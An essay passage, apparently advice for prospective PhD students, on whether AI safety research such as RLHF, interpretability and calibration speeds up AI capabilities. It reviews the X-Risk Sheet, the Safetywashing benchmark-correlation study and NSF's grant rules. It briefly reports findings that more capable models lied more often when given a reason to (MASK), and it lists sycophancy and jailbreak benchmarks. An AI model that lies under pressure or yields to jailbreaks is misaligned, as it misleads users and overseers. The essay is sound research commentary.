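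In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT's success was mostly due to RLHF and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano attributed more of the success to the chat format, to how easily people could try the model, and to the public not knowing how good GPT-3 already was.

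As they talked, Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Habryka estimated that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano readily accepted an increase of that size, and guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the $10 billion would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the same amount of average AI investment, because more of it would go to companies trying to build AGI.

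They still disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, and the evidence is messy. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, appeared a few weeks later and behaved so erratically that Habryka called it economically unviable. It seems to have learned from example conversations without RLHF, but that was an outsider's guess. Two OpenAI models allow a closer comparison, because one learned to imitate highly rated answers and its successor was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests that showed a real but modest improvement. The successor may also have had better training data, so RLHF may not explain all of that improvement.

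Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, sided with Habryka. Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ngo takes this GPT-3 to be a version that had learned from example answers. If so, the finding would count strongly against Christiano. But the sentence that Ngo quotes from OpenAI mentions only GPT-3. If OpenAI meant the ordinary version, the finding shows that training on human input makes a model much more pleasant to use, which Christiano never denied. In either case, the small model had become more useful without becoming as knowledgeable as the large one. Ngo also quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had doubted that RLHF would work but came to think that a real chatbot needed it.

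Researchers pursued RLHF for the sake of safety, but their work probably did bring successful chatbots forward. Even Christiano himself estimates that it sped up ChatGPT by weeks, which is about as much as an exceptional thesis might achieve.

One commenter pointed out that if others would soon have developed RLHF, its safety benefits would have come anyway too. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. This is fair, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits. A student who defends a topic by saying that somebody else would have done it has to discount its benefits equally.

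Ngo's larger complaint is that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all helped build large language models and then applied RLHF to them. Some argued that somebody else would do it otherwise, but Ngo says the person most likely to do it was another alignment researcher. The more ambitious methods that were supposed to follow RLHF mostly haven't been developed. Ngo also describes WebGPT, a model that could search the web. Some alignment researchers worked on it because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and it became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo isn't confident that accelerating AI progress was bad for the world, but thinks that people who repeatedly achieve the opposite of their stated aims shouldn't have much power.

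Christiano wanted researchers to explain which important failure their RLHF work addresses, and he didn't claim that all such work helps safety. He was most interested in failures too rare or too serious to learn about through experience, questions whose answers people can't easily check, and models that have information but don't give it to their users. A thesis on one of these problems is much easier to justify as safety research than one on making a chatbot's answers more popular.

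### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers study how a network arrives at its answers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from Anthropic, describes one mechanism in transformers, called an induction head. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Marie" and predicts "Curie". Induction heads form at the same point in training that models suddenly get better at learning from the text they are given. They may account for most of that ability, though the evidence for large models is only a correlation.

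Within a year, other researchers had used this finding to design a rival to attention. Attention compares every token with every other, so it needs far more computation on long texts. A state space model carries forward a fixed-size summary, and its computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. But such models were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason using two toy tasks that the Anthropic researchers had linked to learning from context. In one, a model has to recall which token followed a special symbol. In the other, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and has to answer "2".

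Small attention models solved both tasks perfectly. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the symbol task, and 86% and 78% on the pairs task. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models were bad at recalling what followed a particular event and at comparing tokens in different places, so they designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One component keeps a record of recent tokens, and another stores selected information for the rest of the text. Multiplying their outputs by other signals from the text lets the model check for a match. H3 scored 100% on the symbol task and 99.8% on the pairs task.

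H3 also predicted ordinary web text well. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer of similar size and 24.0 for the better of the two older state space models. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, at 19.6. However, the older model reached 19.8 when it was also given two attention layers, so interpretability contributed little to the hybrid's advantage.

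*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach and again used tasks from interpretability research to guide the design. Its 335-million-parameter model matched a transformer while using 20% less training compute. If that saving held for frontier models, it would be worth about 33 days, by the same calculation that made a 15% speedup worth 21 days.

Interpretability research has helped people design new architectures. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) reports that researchers on two such papers confirmed that the work on induction heads was a core motivation. But in a discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, Chan wrote that he knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had contributed to the best models. Architectural additions of this kind tend to lose their advantage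 as models grow. Chan's comment is about three years old, so it can't rule out later use.

Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that interpretability has done little for capabilities because it isn't yet good enough to be much use to anyone, and that it will become useful for safety and capabilities at the same time. Better tools could inspire new designs, and could also let developers see whether a model has learned a concept and correct its training faster. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers whose opinions they collected, noted that many techniques for making networks easier to understand also make them perform worse.

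The risk also varies within interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan think fundamental discoveries about how networks work are the most likely to help developers. They see less risk in methods that detect something specific inside a model, and very little in finding another example of a known mechanism. One participant in the discussion of H3 advised researchers to study what models value rather than how they work in general, because any use of the results would then probably be for alignment. Another replied that a narrow study is less likely to uncover problems nobody knew to look for. A student who follows the first participant's advice may therefore give up some of what makes interpretability valuable for safety.

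### Data efficiency

Data efficiency, which the reader who objected to Critch's career advice gave as an example, is a harder case. The reader thought safety might need it mainly because companies in a race may cut corners if collecting enough examples of what people value takes a long time.

The same reader suggested judging such cases by looking for capabilities that safe AI needs and dangerous AI doesn't. General data efficiency fails this test, because a dangerous system would benefit from it just as much. RLHF has also weakened the argument that safety needs data efficiency. Christiano observed that much of the older alignment research is necessary only if learning from human feedback takes an impractical number of examples, and OpenAI's first experiments with human feedback worked surprisingly well.

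A narrower project has a better case. A student could study which pairs of answers to show people so that their choices reveal the most about their preferences, or how a model can detect its own uncertainty about those preferences. This might make post-training a little cheaper but would do much less for pretraining. One way to tell the two kinds of project apart is to ask whether the method would work equally well on ordinary web text. If it would, developers can use it for pretraining, whatever the student intended.

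### Whether alignment can be separated from capabilities

Some people conclude from cases like these that alignment and capabilities are one subject. The LessWrong commenter who thought one PhD student's effect was "about zero" compared AI to nuclear fusion, where research on safety is inseparable from research on making fusion work. Someone who wants to know how an AI will apply a concept in a new situation has to ask how it learns and what architecture it has. Alignment problems also arise in everyday research, such as when a badly chosen reward teaches a model the wrong behavior. The commenter feared that if everyone who worries about alignment left capabilities research, those who remained would be the least inclined to take the danger seriously.

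People who agree that safety and capabilities research are hard to separate can draw opposite conclusions. 80,000 Hours has called the distinction "extremely fuzzy", and inferred that some capabilities work may reduce risk. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay about jobs at frontier developers, argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products. Its author criticises the 80,000 Hours passage. On this view, the fuzzy distinction is a reason to avoid safety jobs at these companies rather than to accept capabilities jobs.

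Recent models provide some evidence that capability and alignment are connected. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, though the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. The post is an overview of its author's intuitions. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that safety methods raise general performance or that capability produces alignment, because developers may improve safety training and models' abilities at the same time.

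Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety and capabilities are connected but separable. Pretraining makes models both more accurate and more robust, and an agent that understands the world better may cause fewer accidents. But a person can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind, and a more intelligent model is also better at doing harm on purpose.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means detecting when an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers usually detect anomalies better, yet some methods improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate. Truthfulness is similar. A model becomes more truthful if it gets more facts right, which raises general capabilities. It also becomes more truthful if it stops producing statements that don't match its internal beliefs, or if it becomes better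 calibrated, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. They advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration and leave accuracy to others.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer the objection that researchers must advance capabilities to have realistic systems to study. They argue that many neglected safety problems don't require advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build better models. This reply is stronger now than in 2022, at least for students, who can download models far more capable than any that existed then. Others argue that a well-intentioned group should build powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any group could keep a large lead, and think that even if one could, the same resources might do more good in safety research.

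Their examples come mostly from simpler systems, and safety looks much harder to separate from capabilities in some of the newest safety research. Ngo points to attempts to automate alignment research, since a model that gets better at it will almost certainly get better at capabilities research too. Many consider methods for judging work that people can't easily check central to safety, but Ngo expects that these methods may also ease the next big bottleneck in training. Calibration or anomaly detection would better suit a student who wants to work on safety with little capability impact, although these may do less to control the systems that people fear most.

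## Tests proposed for papers and grant proposals

Even a thesis on anomaly detection or calibration can raise general capabilities if its method is useful elsewhere, so a student needs a way to judge the project as well as its topic. Researchers and funders have tried three ways: a questionnaire that authors complete about their own paper, side-by-side measurements of safety and capabilities, and rules about which proposals a grant program will consider.

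### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika attached the questionnaire, called the X-Risk Sheet, to their 2022 guide. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger that could permanently cut short humanity's potential. Authors answer 15 questions about their paper, some in a few sentences and others by ticking a box. Eight questions cover the ways the work might make future AI safer, and one at the end leaves room for doubts. The other six cover the balance between safety and general capabilities:

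9. How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
10. How might it hasten general capabilities or a catastrophe?
11. Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already study?
12. Does it help with general goals, such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or following clear instructions?
13. Among people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
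14. Does it improve safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities or the study of AI?

In question 10, authors must argue against their own work. Question 13 relies on the analogy that if clever people tend to be good at something, more capable models may be too. A tick on any of the last four questions counts against the paper, but there is no pass mark, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive.

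They filled in sheets for several existing papers as examples. The sheet for a paper on a method called adversarial training shows that a method can do well on one question and badly on another. The method trains an image classifier on pictures that an attacker has altered to fool it. This makes the classifier harder to fool, but also less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train. The method therefore does very well on question 9, which is about the safety-capabilities balance. But it does badly on an earlier question, which is whether the approach sacrifices capabilities or economic value. If it does, companies under competitive pressure may refuse to use it, and then it would protect nobody.

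Another example is Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among its creators. Under question 10, the creators disclosed that they had modified a popular software library so that GPT-2 generated text faster, which contributes to capabilities research. They still left the box for question 12 empty because other tools already offered similar speedups. This reasoning is sensible, but the sheet doesn't require authors to also discount their safety benefits when other work already offers similar ones.

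### How three papers answered

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty. They gave a model contrasting prompts, such as instructions to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and recorded how its activity differed. By strengthening the honesty pattern, they could make the model more truthful. On question 9, they answered that they only nudge the behavior of a fixed model, so its general capabilities don't broadly improve. On question 10, they suggested that people might become less worried about deceptive models and race harder to build AI.

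Both designers of the sheet co-authored this paper, so its completed sheet should be a good example, but it leaves out some results. The same techniques raised the model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the researchers also applied them to standard tests of science, common sense and reading. A sceptical referee would have asked whether those results belonged under question 11.

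*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to find mistakes in models whose answers nobody can verify. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, one of the two forecasts is wrong, even if nobody knows which. The same approach exposed errors in a superhuman chess engine, whose evaluation sometimes changed drastically when the researchers merely rotated the board.

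They answered question 9 in one sentence: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." Readers can't check what they removed, but this is the only one of the three sheets that describes authors holding something back. On question 10 they conceded that later attempts to make models pass such checks might improve capabilities, as with any evaluation research, but thought their paper was not especially likely to lead to this. They should have mentioned their chess results here. When the engine searched eight times as many positions, which makes it a stronger player, the number of inconsistencies fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Consistency is therefore partly a measure of strength, at least in chess.

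Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, argued that AI has to fit the values of individuals, organizations, nations and humanity as a whole. The paper contains no algorithm or experiment. Asked about the balance, they replied that people who want to improve capabilities should first consider safety in its social context, and that bad actors who might misuse the framework already know what is in it. They appear to have ticked question 14, perhaps because it includes "the study of AI", which covers almost any paper on the subject. If they did, this paper received a warning and the other two did not, although it was the least likely of the three to contribute to a frontier model.

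All three papers conclude that their work helps safety more than capabilities. They may well be right, but none supports its answer to question 9 with a measurement. Authors who expect an embarrassing result also have little reason to fill in the sheet. A completed sheet is therefore weak evidence about a paper, though the answer to question 10 can give a reader something specific to investigate. The sheet is probably more useful to a student who fills it in before starting a project, when the plan is still easy to change, and who asks somebody with no stake in the project to answer question 10.

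The sheet also covers uptake in its part on safety but not in its part on capabilities. In the safety part, authors have to consider whether their results are fragile and whether competitive pressure would stop people from using them. FlashAttention would have received the same tick on question 12 as the faster versions of attention that hardly anyone used, since all of them were work on efficiency.

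### Measuring safety and capabilities together

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise measuring a method's effect on both safety and capabilities, a test that depends less on authors' opinions of their own work. Their worked example is anomaly detection in image classifiers. The safety metric is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal image. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. The capabilities metric is accuracy on ImageNet. Since the two usually rise together, a better AUROC alone doesn't show that a method improves safety more than a general gain in accuracy would.

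Suppose that ordinary classifiers with 70% accuracy have an AUROC of 80%, and those with 76% accuracy have an AUROC of 83%. A new training method that raises a classifier's accuracy from 70% to 76% and its AUROC from 80% to 83% has improved anomaly detection by three points, but any other way of reaching 76% accuracy would have done the same. A method that raises AUROC to 86% while accuracy stays at 70% has improved anomaly detection in a way that better classifiers would not have done anyway. When Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted real models, a method for improving capabilities stayed on the ordinary trend.

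Outlier Exposure, a method Hendrycks and Mazeika had developed earlier with a colleague, aims only to improve anomaly detection. It trains the detector on a wide variety of real anomalies, which makes the detector better at noticing kinds it has never seen.

This test has a looser and a stricter version. A method passes the looser version if it improves safety by more than the ordinary trend predicts, even if it also raises capabilities. Under the stricter version, which Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest for more cautious researchers, the method should barely raise capabilities. They sometimes call the balance between safety and capabilities a ratio, but calculating a literal ratio would be misleading. Adversarial training would have a negative ratio because it lowers accuracy, and a method that left accuracy unchanged would have an infinite ratio even if it barely improved safety.

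This test can miss an advance in capabilities if it uses the wrong metric. FlashAttention computes exactly the same output as ordinary attention, so a researcher who trained a model with each for the same number of steps would find no difference in accuracy and might report no effect on capabilities. The effect appears only in the time or money needed to reach that accuracy, so students who use this test should report training time or cost as well as test scores. Results from a small model may also not hold for a large one.

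Some research produces nothing to measure. The discovery of induction heads didn't change any model's score, but it helped other researchers design new architectures. The same is true of a theorem or a convincing argument that some approach will work.

### How the "Safetywashing" study worked

A student who measures a safety metric also needs to know whether the metric is any good. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, examined many popular safety benchmarks to see whether more capable models automatically score better on them. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

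For language models, they worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and rescaled each test so that its average was 0 and its variance was 1.
2. They combined the twelve results into one capabilities score per model.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

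The capabilities score is a weighted sum,

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one test. A standard technique called principal component analysis chooses the weights so that the scores spread the models as far apart as possible. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a tiny version of Qwen scored −7.56. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

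To compare rankings, the researchers used Spearman's correlation. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety. Four of them are one place out, so the sum is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly opposite rankings give −100%.

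Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% a low correlation. For comparison, the twelve capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capabilities. The table gives some results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
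|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing what people consider right or wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups of people | 33.2% |
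| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Models' scores on tests of what they know about ethics correlated with their capabilities, but their scores on tests of how they behave did not. Ren and colleagues suggest this as a possible pattern but advise checking it by measurement, because predictions based on plausible arguments had often been poor. In robustness, for example, scores on older collections of tricky sentences correlated with capabilities, while resistance to jailbreaks did not.

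Calibration shows that the formula can matter as much as the topic. Two common measures are the root-mean-square calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, and the Brier score, which compares each prediction with the actual outcome. For chat models, the first had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, but the second had one of 95.5%. The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two parts:

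Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right when it has that confidence. A lower Brier score is better. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The first part of the score is zero for both, but the second part is 0.25 for the less accurate model and 0.09 for the more accurate one. A student who chooses calibration to avoid capabilities work could therefore end up doing it anyway by trying to improve the Brier score across different models.

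### What a correlation can and cannot show about a paper

A high correlation means that building a more capable model usually raises the safety score, but not that every method that raises the score makes models more capable. Zou and colleagues improved TruthfulQA results while keeping the underlying model fixed, so the gain can't have come from training a larger one. The correlation of 81.2% is still a reason to check whether general capabilities changed too, which only a separate measurement can show.

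Some researchers also use a benchmark for something other than its score. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions, intended partly for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. Ren and colleagues count its 77.7% correlation with capabilities against it. That criticism is fair if a researcher simply trains a model to answer more of the questions, but much weaker if the experiment measures how often a non-expert can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

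A low correlation with capabilities shows only that more capable models don't automatically do better on a benchmark, not that the benchmark measures anything important. A negative correlation often points to a neglected problem. For example, more capable models know more about biological weapons, so reducing that risk takes deliberate work.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study by its researchers, gives a different reason to choose topics with low correlations. It advises concentrating on safety problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. On this view, work on a closely correlated benchmark is wasteful even if it does no harm, because the problem will shrink as models improve. The summary also warns that correlations change. TruthfulQA seemed less tied to scale when models were weaker, and the researchers expected sycophancy to become more tied to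 scale too. A student starting a five-year PhD can't assume that a benchmark independent of capabilities today will still be independent at the end.

The study also leaves out several areas that interest cautious students, including interpretability and anomaly detection, because they lacked well-established benchmarks. For these areas, a student has to rely on the two-metric test or on judgement.

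### Results from newer models

Later studies mostly support the distinction between knowledge and behavior. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by questioning a model twice. It first gives the model a reason to lie, such as a request for a misleading press statement, and then asks about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believes. The model counts as lying if the two answers conflict, and as inaccurate if its belief is wrong.

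Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to know more but also to lie more. However, the honesty score counts any answer that isn't a lie as honest, including evasions, so a developer could raise it by training a model to dodge awkward questions.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by ratings on LMArena, the user-voting site listed in the table above as Chatbot Arena. Another study used the same leaderboard to measure alignment. A researcher who reports a low correlation should name the capabilities metric, since a different one might have given a different result.

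Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. After seven models they seemed to have found a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 between recognizing harmless behavior by other agents and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The study of 26 chat models is less vulnerable to this problem, but many of its models belong to the same few families, so they aren't 26 independent cases.

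Wang and colleagues also found that a single benchmark's correlation with capability depended on how they scored it. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each is safe. The official score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was only 0.16 for specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless.

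F1 has a worse flaw here, because it can reward a program that answers "unsafe" every time. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, that program gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. A thesis could therefore report an improvement in F1 without having made anything safer.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (November 2026) extended the concern to benchmarks of harmful answers. The researchers paired the prompts from each of five benchmarks with each benchmark's scoring method and tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations. Changing the scoring method altered the results more than changing the prompts did, and models in the middle of the ranking moved substantially. Any correlation calculated from such rankings may therefore also depend heavily on the scoring method.

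### A funder's rule

Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, because researchers can attract money by describing ordinary capabilities work as safety work. A funder can respond by restricting what it will pay for. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, did this in a program run with two private funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures.

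NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered about $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. It excluded machine learning projects without a specific focus on safety, and proposals that improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. Applicants had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which their system would be safe and explain how they would test it. NSF's reviewers, usually including three to ten people from outside the agency, judged the proposals.

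This is stronger than self-assessment because applicants have to convince people who don't benefit from the project. It would have stopped somebody from calling a more accurate classifier a safety project merely because accurate classifiers make fewer dangerous mistakes. But the rule concerns only how a project improves safety, so a new way to make models cope with unusual conditions would qualify even if it also made training much cheaper. Applicants had to write four special sections, on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and its validation, and none of these covers side effects on general capabilities.

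The program also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, although Ren and colleagues found that more capable models aren't automatically better at resisting jailbreaks. NSF may have had good reasons, such as funding security research elsewhere, but the exclusion shows that a program's scope is a poor guide to which topics have the best balance.

NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, many of which concern robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems. One stress-tests self-driving software with rare but realistic situations, and another studies power grids during unusual events. A project at Harvard develops mathematical guarantees for generative AI such as ChatGPT. A doctoral student on the self-driving or power-grid project would probably have little effect on frontier models, but mainly because of the area of application rather than the rule. The last deadline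 was in January 2024, so new applicants would need to check the current rules of any funder they apply to.

### Trying the tests on past research

Past research with known results gives some idea of how well the tests work. The table gives a rough judgement of what each test would have found.

| Work | X-Risk Sheet | Two-metric test | NSF's rule | Uptake by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Warning about efficiency | Same accuracy, much faster | Excluded | Wide |
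| Approximate attention | Warning about efficiency | Less arithmetic, often no faster | Excluded | Very little |
| DPO | Warning about helpfulness | Depends on the preferences used | Depends on the stated purpose | Meta used it for Llama 3 |
| Induction heads | Little warning | Nothing to measure | Allowed | None known in the best models as of 2023 |
| Outlier Exposure | Little warning | Better detection, probably little else | Allowed | No notable use for capabilities as of 2022 |

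The tests separate capabilities research from safety research reasonably well, but they are much worse at predicting which capabilities research will matter. Only the two-metric test could have distinguished FlashAttention from the methods that developers ignored, and only if the researchers had measured running time instead of counting arithmetic operations. DPO and RLHF are difficult for all three tests to classify because both methods work equally well whether people prefer honest answers or better code.

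None of the tests covers replaceability either. Two students could fill in identical sheets and report identical measurements even if one was a month ahead of a rival group and the other was years ahead of everybody. Students can add two questions, whether a frontier developer would want the method and how soon somebody else would find it. An engineer at a frontier developer could probably answer both better than the student, but asking an engineer also draws the developer's attention to the method.

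## What a prospective student can check about a group

The X-Risk Sheet and similar tests require a finished paper or at least a detailed plan, and most applicants have neither. They have to judge a research group instead, meaning an advisor and their students and postdocs (researchers who recently finished a doctorate). Choosing a group often narrows the topic too. *On the shoulders of students?* (2011) cites a survey in Quebec in which science students were more likely to choose a supervisor before a research subject, while students in the social sciences and humanities tended to choose the subject first.

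### Why groups in one department differ

Professors in the same department may have quite different research goals. One might be trying to make training cheaper while another tries to prove why training works at all. Some advisors have a project ready for each new student, and others let students find their own. Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, said on a 2021 panel hosted by AI Safety Support that students there set their own agendas, so the center's research was a collection of half-formed student projects. Many concerned learning from human feedback, but at least one student worked on interpretability and another on game theory.

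Grants explain some of the difference. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025, and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. They suspect that professors who need grants for promotion pursue what they can get funded rather than what they consider most important, though they ask for evidence on how common this is. If they are right, a young professor who has just won a grant for efficient training will need students for that project, while an older colleague with a permanent post can let a student explore other topics.

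Students who bring their own funding depend less on the advisor's grants. NSF's *GRFP Final Eval Report 2014* (2014) compared winners of the agency's graduate fellowships with similar applicants who had narrowly missed one. The winners reported more flexibility in choosing a research project but fewer opportunities for training. The evaluation covered fellowships in all the sciences from 1994 to 2011, so it is only a rough guide to machine learning today.

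Access to computing power varies even more. In a survey for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), the typical academic AI researcher could use four GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, for days at a time. But according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, some researchers can use the internal clusters of companies such as Google, Meta and NVIDIA through joint projects and internships. These clusters have hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, so a student with such a partner may have a hundred times as many as a labmate without one. That student can test an idea at a scale that developers find convincing, and the company may learn the result before anyone else.

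A large number of chips is still a poor measure of a group's effect. The chips may belong to the public, since one Swiss respondent to the survey expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s soon. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) also concludes that chips do not guarantee influence among leading papers on language processing, although it cites research on foundation models (large, general-purpose models) that found a link between GPUs and citations.

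Students also differ in how closely they work with their advisors. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) sorts computer scientists into three groups by independence. During the PhD, the most independent group wrote 49% of their papers with their advisors, and the least independent group wrote 69%. The most independent group and the middle group had advisors of similar academic standing, so an applicant can't tell from a professor's standing how much freedom students will have.

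Finally, groups differ in whether they release code and models. Some publish well-maintained code with every paper, so a company's engineers can try the method in an afternoon, while others publish only the paper. One group's ideas can therefore be much easier for developers to use than another's, even when the ideas are equally good.

### What researchers advise

Most published advice on choosing an advisor concerns the quality of the training. In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Gleave (2020) advised readers to aim for top groups and to weigh the quality of the program above the chance to work on topics they consider important, because students often change topic and only the top universities have professors in every area of AI. Gleave added that in popular areas it's hard to keep up by reading published work alone. A later essay by Gleave suggested asking whether the supervisor is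 a good researcher, a good mentor, and interested in AI safety, and how freely students can choose their projects.

Joining a top group is excellent advice for learning, but it can also increase a student's effect on AI capabilities. A group that hears about new results before the papers appear is close to the frontier, and its students' ideas probably have a better chance of reaching a developer. Freedom to choose projects improves a student's training and also lets them turn down bottleneck work.

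Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, is also mainly about training. It recommends doing early research projects with someone who supervises well and has time, which usually isn't the most famous professor. It also suggests asking whether the university offers other good topics to switch to. Members of the 2021 panel gave similar advice. Pablo Moreno suggested asking current students how happy they are and how much freedom they have. Stephen Casper thought applicants worry too much about finding a supervisor who works explicitly on AI safety and too little about the other people in the lab. Lewis Hammond pointed out that postdocs may do most of the supervising if the professor is very busy. In that case, an applicant should also find out what the postdocs work on.

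Most advice on capability impact comes from discussions of jobs at companies. Expert 9 in the 80,000 Hours survey recommended looking at the team and the type of work, not just the organization. Some companies that safety researchers criticise have teams that care about alignment, and there are large teams speeding up capabilities at some companies that talk a great deal about safety. The same reasoning applies to universities, where a department with a well-known safety center may also have a group that works on faster training.

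In a 2020 guide, Gleave pointed out that engineers who build a company's shared software speed up all of its research. Gleave considered this good at a company focused on beneficial AI and possibly harmful at one that pursues AGI without a strong commitment to safety. Similarly, a doctoral student who maintains a group's training code may write a harmless thesis while the code helps every other project in the group.

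Two of the 80,000 Hours experts warned about the influence of colleagues. Expert 1 had noticed that staff at companies that build frontier models tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and advised people to assume that their surroundings will influence them. Expert 4 recommended keeping friends who worry about AI and continuing to read about the risks. A PhD lasts longer than many jobs, so this advice applies at least as much to students.

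### Sorting the papers

In *The Definitive ‘what do I ask/look for’ in a PhD Advisor Guide*, Andrew Kuznetsov expects an applicant to have between half an hour and a day with each lab, so it makes sense to look up as much as possible before visiting.

An applicant can start by collecting all the papers the group has published in the past three years and sorting them into topics such as training efficiency, reasoning, robustness and applications. The topic should depend on what is new in each paper's method rather than on its title. The applicant can also count separately the papers with a student as first author, since the first author usually did most of the work. This shows how the group's students have been spending their time, which a research statement on a website may not.

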